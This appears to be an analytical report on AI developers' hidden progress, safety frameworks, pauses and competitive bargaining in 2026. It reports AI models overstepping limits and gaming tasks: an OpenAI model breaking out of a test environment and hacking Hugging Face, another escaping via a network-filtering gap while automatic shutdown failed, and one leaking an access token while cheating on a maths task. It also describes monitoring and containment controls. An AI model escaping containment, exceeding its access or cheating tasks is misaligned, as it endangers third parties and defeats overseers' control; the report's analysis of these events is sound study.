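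Anthropic's staff gave a number similar to Cotra's estimate. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is less impressive than it looks, because others convert gains in labour into progress quite differently. Redwood Research guessed that about a fivefold gain in labour would double progress, while Anthropic's own estimate in the spring implied that doubling would take a gain nearer fortyfold. A rival that obtained the poll results could therefore conclude either that Anthropic had more than doubled its pace or that it was nowhere near doubling it.

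Anthropic has also published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data can't support a forecast that long. "Under human supervision" could also mean that a person approves every experiment or that a person reads a weekly summary, so a rival can't learn much from the estimate about how many steps at Anthropic still need a person's approval.

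In the clearest recent statement about the role people still play, METR said it understood that AI could not yet make very significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff told it of early signs that this might change soon.

### Proofs, revenue, filings and leaks

Outsiders can also learn about an unreleased model from its results. Parekh reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is more than 150 years old. The mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude. Rivals could tell from this that Anthropic had a hidden model strong enough to help an expert with research mathematics. A published proof is very good evidence of capability because it can't be exaggerated and others can check it without access to the model.

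But a proof sets only a lower bound, and only in one field. Outsiders can't tell from it how many attempts failed or how much the mathematician contributed. Parekh puts the cost of the 36-hour research run at $1,250 at current list prices and about $3,900 at the price Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. At those prices, a company could make thousands of other runs that nobody hears about. Mathematics also resembles the well-specified tasks in METR's assessment in that a computer can check the answer, so a rival can't infer from a proof how well the model chooses which experiments to run.

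Revenue is easier to observe but more misleading. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total, which can happen even if neither company grows faster than before.

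Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about their risks, and rivals can read these disclosures too. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its filing before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic had already defined this threshold in its public safety policy. Progress must reach, or be expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. A careful rival could combine the August statement with the filing and conclude that Anthropic's pace was close to twice that earlier rate and probably rising. That is about what METR found. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed the threshold.

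Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June productivity figures came days after the company filed to go public. They included a 76% success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A company about to sell shares has reason to seem ahead, but investors can sue if it misleads them, so rivals can't simply discount everything it publishes.

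Outsiders can also learn about internal models from staff. Parekh relays Axios's reporting, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, that many employees no longer believe their best internal models can be released safely. A rival would learn from this that something about the models alarmed employees, but not how capable the models were. An engineer who moves to another company could know much more, including what the old employer's internal models scored and which checks it had dropped, but that knowledge would quickly go out of date.

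### What the redactions hide

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

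Mowshowitz says the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra says they include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Rivals therefore know roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how it does so or what might slow it down.

There is some justification for disclosing Anthropic's pace but not its methods. A rival that learned the methods could copy them and speed up, whatever it believed about the race. Knowledge of Anthropic's pace has a less certain effect. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, it can make rivals more or less careful, depending mainly on how close they are. Anthropic's stated reason covers only the methods, and the company let METR publish the estimate of about two, which gives an indication of its pace.

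Nobody outside can check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR noted that much of what it had to leave out could be interpreted in more than one way, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

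Redactions were a much smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. The companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The difference may come from the subject matter. Companies gain little commercially from hiding how they contain their agents, whereas details of how they speed up research would help competitors. If so, outside assessments will reveal more about safety than about which developers are ahead.

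### What the law adds

Anthropic volunteered almost all of the detail about its pace. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz observes that the 186-page August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. The laws and codes in California, New York and the EU that Maheshwari and colleagues describe are about the risks of internal use. A rival could judge where it stands from an internal model's score, the date staff began using it and the speed of the research it supports, but the developer can report that the model carries little risk without disclosing any of these.

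Securities law made Anthropic disclose some of this information only because it was selling shares to the public. A developer that stays private makes no such filing. A developer that belongs to a much larger company may not have to describe its AI research in as much detail, because the same event matters less to the parent company's investors.

Voluntary disclosure has another weakness as a guide to who is ahead. Anthropic chose to invite METR. If only companies comfortable with what an assessor would find invite one, a rival can't tell from the others' silence whether they are slower or faster. METR's November figures cover only Anthropic, so they don't help Anthropic judge how far OpenAI or Google DeepMind has got.

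### Whether the gap will widen

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the gap to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argued in December that leading companies might eventually stop releasing anything close to their best models unless a rule required it. He believes releases will have more downsides for a company and be less useful.

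He starts from the premise that the same delay hides more progress when research moves faster. This is correct, and it matters a great deal to governments and the public, who don't speed up along with the companies. It matters less to a competitor that speeds up by the same amount. If a model is 2.3 months ahead at everyone's current pace, a rival needs 2.3 months to match it, however large the advance is.

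Patel also expects the delay to get longer. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, prepare its products and cloud partners, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. There is some evidence for a longer delay. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow down releases, and the employees who doubt that their models can be released at all would presumably want to wait even longer.

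Other evidence suggests that the gap may not grow. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, which postpones internal use as well as release. AI can also do much of the work of a release, including writing the filters. And Patel himself argues that a company must solve the safety problems of a public release before it can trust a model to build its successor. A company that did this would have less work left at release, so the delay would grow mainly at companies that used their models internally without solving those problems first.

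His third reason is that a company could earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to today's models. But the research needs computing power now, and customers help to pay for it. Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue buys computing power, which produces better models and more revenue. A company that held back its best models while a rival sold comparable ones would lose some of that revenue. It might still hold them back if investors covered the loss, or if computing power became so scarce that each chip was worth more in research than in serving customers. Until then, selling a weaker version or releasing the model later seems more likely than selling nothing.

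Patel's last argument is that companies might keep their models private to avoid a political backlash if each release threatened more jobs. He concedes that AI has not yet started to automate white-collar jobs from end to end, so this is a prediction. Secrecy can also provoke a reaction. After METR published its redacted assessment, the journalist Kelsey Piper called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea.

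METR's dated snapshots could test the forecast directly. Brinton's seven-month average can't show whether the gap was growing, but the same calculation for each month could. Researchers would have to allow for the effect of single events. Accounting for the Fable rollback, which was one company's decision about one model, raised his average from about 5 points to 5.4.

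## Whether developers loosened or kept their human gates

There appears to be no direct public evidence of pre-emptive loosening, in which a developer drops a human check because it fears what a rival might be doing out of sight. But developers have stated in writing when rivals' conduct may change their precautions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide whether to slow down.

### Framework clauses about rivals

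A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what precautions each one requires. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 the company added that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. According to The Decoder, the overall level of risk also must not increase.

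This clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies only once a rival has released a model, which everyone can see. It does not permit OpenAI to loosen its requirements pre-emptively on a suspicion about a rival's internal model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but in August it started rewriting the framework, so the clause may be dropped.

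Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also lets Google consider what other "publicly available models" can do when it decides whether a model that could help attackers is safe enough to release. Google reasons that its own release would add little risk if those models are just as capable and have few safeguards. This allowance applies only to external release. A separate rule for models that could greatly speed up AI research also covers high-risk internal use, and it does not let Google relax its safeguards on use because of rivals' models.

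Protection against theft is an exception. Google may decide that its security for a model, including one that accelerates research, is adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. Outsiders can't easily observe a company's security, so Google might have to rely on what it believes about its rivals' security.

Anthropic's clause depends much more directly on beliefs about competitors. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits it to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information"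 to tell whether the commitment applies.

Suppose Anthropic builds such a model. It would have to delay if it knew that every competitor was far behind, but not if it knew that one had caught up, or if it couldn't tell. Hidden progress therefore removes the obligation only when Anthropic really is far ahead, which is when it could most easily wait.

| Developer | What rivals' conduct can change | Trigger | Does it depend on rivals' hidden work? |
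|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Required safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | No |
| Google (April 2026) | Safeguards against misuse on release | Similar public models have few safeguards | No |
| Google (April 2026) | Security against theft | Others protect similar models no better | Possibly |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The duty to delay development and deployment | Anthropic lacks clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | Yes |

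Anthropic may soon have to apply its clause, because the clause defines "highly capable" by a threshold for automated AI research that the company told investors it "may imminently meet". Its chief executive has since written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to imagine clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have such a model.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its commitment

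On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* attributed the change to growing commercial pressure.

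Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, so in that sense the change was pre-emptive. But its stated worry was that rivals would carry on without safeguards, and it could have that worry even if it saw everything they did. Kaplan was talking about progress that was already visible.

Anthropic also changed a promise about future decisions rather than a check its staff already carried out. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause when the commitment doesn't apply, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it justifies a high level of risk partly by pointing to other developers, it has to set out what it knows about their models and safeguards. The decision then needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. These steps make it harder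 for Anthropic to loosen its controls because of a rumour, but they set no standard for how much evidence about a competitor is enough.

### Shorter testing before release

In July 2026, some outside testers said developers were giving them far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reported that a usage cap on a single shared connection limited how much some testers could do in that time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed such problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

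This is the clearest sign of loosening in the industry, but the evidence is limited. Axios didn't say how many testers had less time or which developers had reduced it. The testing also comes before a public release, so shortening it gets the model to customers sooner and reduces the deployment lag, without necessarily changing how the developer uses the model for research.

Competition for customers is enough to explain the cuts in testing time. Axios described companies racing to get new models to market, and a company can see its competitors' launches. None of the testers reported that a developer had cut their time because it feared a competitor's unreleased model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also planned in 2025 to use more automated testing so that its assessments could keep up with its own frequent model updates.

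Checks on internal use didn't follow the same trend. Anthropic added its 24-hour test for Mythos Preview in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a developer could give outside testers more time before release and still have weak controls during training and internal testing, where they matter most.

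### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. By his account, OpenAI failed to monitor the model because it misjudged its own system, not because it was guessing about another developer's.

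Outside experts thought OpenAI might also have failed to follow its own framework. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if such an attack didn't count as a "Critical" capability, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. OpenAI then slowed down several times, and Anthropic did so later in the year.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Work affected | Main reason given |
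|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses about two weeks of reinforcement learning and holds back its largest planned run | Training | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking skills of its coming model, Astra |
| September | OpenAI pauses training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models | Training and internal use | A model's escape on September 20 |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Poor results in alignment tests |
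| November | Anthropic moves a pretraining run to January | Training | Better security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor | Internal use | A first step towards limiting AI that improves itself |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August measures to the attack and Astra's skills. The company also made monitoring compulsory when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for completing tasks. The monitoring required about 20% more computing power and was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

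The September escape tested that arrangement. An internal model used a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided to abandon the model's training and start a new run.

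OpenAI has since tightened its controls on research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a gate to research, though OpenAI was still working on the details. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that OpenAI now trains models offline and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

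Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, calls this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing development because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour. But cancelling a release doesn't in itself stop a company from using the model for research, and a rival would learn less about OpenAI's progress than if the model had come out.

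Security incidents and test results explain all of these decisions well. Uncertainty about rivals would have pushed OpenAI the other way, so it was at most a weaker influence than the incidents. Public pressure may also have contributed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions employees' resignations and viral warnings from former researchers.

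Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing a training run frees some chips for customers, so the pauses may have set OpenAI back less than they appear to. They also didn't stop product launches for long, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than a month after the August announcement. Even so, OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

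### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic postponed a pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This delay is harder to attribute to an incident, because Dario Amodei said the company was not responding to a security incident or a credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

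Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a typical lead is three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The real loss is probably smaller, because staff can keep improving existing models and testing research ideas while they wait.

This is the best single case against pre-emptive loosening. Anthropic slowed down even though it couldn't see what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in-house. But its rivals' progress was partly visible, because OpenAI had publicly paused some of its most important training twice in the previous three months. Those pauses would have made a delay seem less risky. If they did reassure Anthropic, one developer's visible restraint made it easier for another to slow down.

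Anthropic had other reasons too. Amodei had publicly called for AI development to slow down in September, and Anthropic would have lost credibility if it had then carried on at full speed. It had also listed on the stock market less than two weeks before he announced the delay, and was asking for new legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the rules he proposes.

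The 14-day wait is a more direct test because it limits the use of new models to speed up AI research. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research to make future models more capable, far longer than the 24-hour wait it introduced for Mythos Preview. However, this sets research back by much less than two weeks, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research a fifth faster, Anthropic would lose a little under three days of work at the old speed.

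Anthropic announced the wait only on November 30 and describes it as experimental, so nobody yet knows whether the company will keep it when a rival releases a better model. Even if it does, a release is visible, so this would not show how the company behaves when it can only suspect that it is behind.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Such hidden constraints make it difficult to infer motives from any one delay.

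Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies usually then become more interested in the same practice. Gates can spread this way only if recruits know about them, as they could with an announced 14-day wait. That rules out hidden gates, such as a code review rule that nobody outside the company has heard of.

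### Offers to slow down if others do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both spoke favourably of slowing down if everyone did. Amodei now supports a slower pace, but he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic's delay went further than the January remarks because the company didn't wait for every competitor to agree.

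Similarly, Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult.

More than 1,100 AI workers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to help pace AI development. According to headlines that The AI Daily Brief collected, the signatories included leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies endorsed the statement.

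This evidence suggests that competition makes developers move faster than many of their own people would like, but it doesn't separate the effects of known competition from those of hidden competition. A company that knew exactly how far its rivals had got would still lose ground by slowing down alone. Secrecy makes it harder to catch a company that breaks an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, but that is a different problem from fear of being behind.

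Money is another explanation. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, but they did not say that better information about rivals would change the executives' minds. Competition law may also discourage joint restraint even where companies want it. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Government rules would reduce the need for rivals to agree among themselves.

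A promise to slow down if others do also commits a company to little when nobody expects the others to agree. The company can gain a reputation for caution without changing anything. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are therefore stronger evidence of willingness to slow down than the remarks at Davos or the endorsements of the statement.

### Whether rivals already race as hard as they can

One view in debates about AI transparency is that hidden progress hardly matters, because developers will race about as hard as they can whatever they learn about each other. On this view, people in the industry and their investors also know roughly what is going on, so secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. If this is correct, rivals wouldn't speed up because a breakthrough was announced or become more reckless because it was hidden.

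In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still had gates that slowed them down, although the view, taken literally, implies that no developer still has such gates. OpenAI was using a fifth more computing power for some of its training so that it could monitor its models. If all its research had needed that much more, its software progress would have slowed by about 8%, according to the formula that Tadepalli uses, with computing power given a weight of 0.45. Anthropic had postponed a training run and was about to add a two-week wait.

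A defender of the view could reply that some of these gates save time in the long run. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. A company that cared only about speed would still want to catch such accidents, since cleaning up takes time. Developers might therefore keep monitoring and sandboxing their models even in an all-out race.

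This reply doesn't explain a voluntary six-week delay when there had been no incident. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's account that its pauses hurt its competitive position, unless the company expected that skipping them would lead to an accident that hurt it more.

A weaker and more plausible version of the argument is that developers are already spending as much as they can on chips and researchers, so news about a rival wouldn't make them spend more. But if so, giving up human gates is one of the few ways a worried company could still go faster, which would make the gates more vulnerable to uncertainty about rivals.

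News about a rival can also change how fast a company can move, even if it is already trying its hardest. Researchers who learn that a rival has made a method work know where to look, and the news can help their company raise money. Hidden progress could therefore slow competitors down without affecting their willingness to take risks, which is one reason the argument about motivation isn't enough to determine whether secrecy is good or bad for safety.

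The companies know roughly where their rivals stand, which is a better reason to think that uncertainty adds little. If Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, none of them should expect to find a rival years ahead. But they may still not know who is ahead by a few months, and Anthropic may not know whether its duty to delay applies.

### The missile gap

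Nobody can yet compare what an AI developer believed about a rival's hidden work with what the rival was actually doing. Such a comparison became possible for the American "missile gap" scare of 1957 to 1961 once the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but they covered too little of the country to rule one out. Satellites photographed far more of it from August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had drastically cut its estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

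President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap for years, partly because of the U-2 photographs. He couldn't use them to reassure the public without revealing a secret programme, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The highest estimates of Soviet strength tended to come from the Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles and bombers if people believed them. An AI company's estimates of its rivals could be biased in the same way if the staff who make them want a larger budget or fewer restrictions.

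The American missile build-up is only a loose parallel to dropping human gates, because a bigger arsenal doesn't necessarily mean weaker safety. The Air Force's airborne alert is a closer parallel. Commanders feared that a surprise missile attack would destroy their bombers on the ground, so they kept some in the air, armed with hydrogen bombs. In January 1961, one of these planes broke up over North Carolina, and two bombs fell to the ground without causing a nuclear explosion.

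Even after the truth about Soviet missiles was known, the Air Force continued routine airborne alerts until 1968, when a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. The Soviet Union was building more missiles by then, so fear of a surprise attack was less exaggerated. But the sequence suggests that a risky practice adopted under uncertainty can outlast the uncertainty, and that an accident may do more to end it than better information. OpenAI's main pauses in 2026 also followed accidents.

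The antitrust lawsuit, or the Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack that TechSpot mentions, could eventually provide comparable evidence about AI by making internal documents public. The most useful documents would record what unreleased models executives thought their rivals had when they decided to keep or drop a human check. Historians could then compare those beliefs with the rivals' own records.

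## What a hidden lead can be used for

A developer that is secretly ahead could use its lead to speed up its own research, build better products, spend more time on safety or bargain with its rivals. Secrecy hinders research little, because the research doesn't depend on others knowing about the lead. Bargaining is harder, because a rival has to believe the lead exists before it will give anything up.

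### Research and products

On September 5, 2026, two days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months and would ship them at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027. The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post.

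Sottiaux used to run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and by June he was in charge of the company's core product platform, according to Fortune (2026). He was well placed to see what Astra did for products, but what he posted is weaker evidence about research on new models. He didn't say which plans had moved or how many hadn't, and he was promoting a model that had just gone on sale. The six-month figure is also imprecise, since DevDay was on September 29, about nine months before mid-2027.

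OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says only that staff got the model "weeks before launch", so the post doesn't show a six-month lead over rivals. If staff had the model from early July, they had used it for less than three months by DevDay. Finishing a full year's work in that time would take a fourfold speed-up. But a company can also bring a launch forward by prioritizing it over other projects, or because engineers become free sooner than expected, in which case the speed-up could be much smaller.

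A developer can use a hidden model to improve its products without revealing the model. OpenAI's engineers used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing down Codex in a test environment. Their fix made each turn 25 times as fast to start or complete, but it also raised peak memory use by about 30%. A customer who noticed such an improvement couldn't tell which model had found the problem. If the developer sells access to the model itself, however, rivals can test it.

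The best figures for research are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

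OpenAI warns that overall progress probably isn't rising as fast as these measures. The measures also cover coding agents in general, so they can't show how much OpenAI gained from having Astra before anyone else. That gain depends on how much better Astra was than the models its rivals could use, including their own unreleased ones.

The advantage didn't necessarily end when Astra came out. On September 8, when rivals had been able to use Astra for five days, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had used about 10,000 agents running a next-generation model it described as "significantly more capable" than Astra. As Liberty points out, by the time competitors get one generation of a model, its developer may already be working with the next.

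### Keeping a tool from rivals without hiding it

Developers also care about access to each other's public models. On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic acted after learning that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

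Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using its models to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools but said it was comparing the models' performance and safety, which it called "industry standard". The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

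The two companies' accounts support different conclusions. If OpenAI's engineers were using Claude to write code, a leading developer with good models of its own still found a rival's tool worth having. If they were only running comparisons, they wanted to know how OpenAI's models compared with Claude. Anthropic's decision is easier to interpret, since it was willing to let OpenAI measure Claude but not build with it.

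Anthropic's distinction matters for hidden leads because a developer could publish every test score of its newest model and still be the only company whose research the model speeds up. Most of the research advantage therefore comes from exclusive use, and secrecy only keeps rivals from knowing there is a lead to respond to.

However, a company that keeps a model to itself can't sell it. Liberty cites a report that Meta, which builds competing models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, so Anthropic evidently doesn't turn away every rival. OpenAI also gave up what Sottiaux called its biggest advantage by releasing Astra. The Financial Times described the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI may have valued a visible lead more than exclusive use of Astra, or it may have had little left to protect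 once a better model was running in-house.

### Time for caution

A developer can use a hidden lead to be more careful, since it can do so without telling anyone. But it can't see how far along its rivals are, so it doesn't know how long it can delay without losing its lead.

Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead of its closest rival, meaning the rival would need six months at its current pace to get where the developer is now. Given what the developer can't see, its true position could be anywhere from three months behind to nine months ahead. It is considering a pause, during which the rival would keep going.

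The table shows where pauses of different lengths would leave it. The last two columns give the chance that it ends up behind. One assumes that six months is the most likely lead and that the probability falls steadily towards both ends of the range. The other assumes that all leads in the range are equally likely.

| Length of pause | Lead left if the best guess is right | Full range afterwards | Chance of being behind, six months likeliest | Chance of being behind, all values equally likely |
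|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | −3 to +9 | 8% | 25% |
| 1 month | 5 months | −4 to +8 | 15% | 33% |
| 3 months | 3 months | −6 to +6 | 33% | 50% |
| 6 months | 0 | −9 to +3 | 75% | 75% |

A developer that knew it was six months ahead could pause for five months and still lead by one. If it is unsure of its lead and will accept at most a 10% chance of ending up behind, it can pause for about nine days in the more favourable column. In the other column, it can't pause at all, because its chance of being behind is already 25%.

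Uncertainty about who is ahead discourages a developer from being cautious when falling behind would be much worse for it than losing part of a lead, as in a winner-take-all race. If each month of lead were worth the same to the developer whether it was ahead or behind, a month's pause would always lose it the same amount, and the uncertainty wouldn't affect its decision about whether to pause.

The developer could also pause for a month at a time and watch what its rivals release. This would protect it against some bad surprises, since it could stop waiting if a rival released a strong model. Confirming that a rival is behind would be harder, because a rival that releases nothing may be struggling or may be keeping a better model in-house.

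A pause can also set a developer back less than its length suggests. On August 7, OpenAI restricted research with Astra to more secure environments because of the model's hacking skills. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total and that the total dropped by only about 2%.

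OpenAI therefore lost little computing time by being careful with Astra, though some of the work its researchers did instead was presumably less valuable. But if the danger comes from AI progress in general, restricting one model does little to slow that progress when researchers can move their chips to another.

Another option is to use the hidden model for safety work. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and safety, and that most of its Astra-class reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 was meant to test safety and security improvements. Safety work still takes resources away from building the next model, but a developer can choose how much to divert and quickly reverse the decision if a rival turns out to be closer than expected.

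### Bargaining when the gap is unknown

A leader might also offer its rivals a deal to avoid a race. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when such a deal can hold without anyone to enforce it.

In the paper's model, two states do AI research, and one starts ahead. Each discovery by either state has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both sides. Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for every new one the leader makes. The gap stays the same, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without doing the research. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

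In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

The effect depends on the stakes. If losing the race is a quarter as bad as in this example, the leader breaks the pact at every gap, since it has less to fear from a race. A large gap prevents a race when ordinary advances are worth little, because a laggard that is far enough behind will give up or accept a deal. But no gap prevents a race when those advances are worth a great deal. AI companies already earn a lot from ordinary advances, so they may be closer to this second case.

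A leader that wants a laggard to stop racing can share technology with it. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. If the leader paid the laggard to stop instead, the gap would grow until the leader no longer had a reason to pay, and a laggard that foresaw this might refuse the money from the start.

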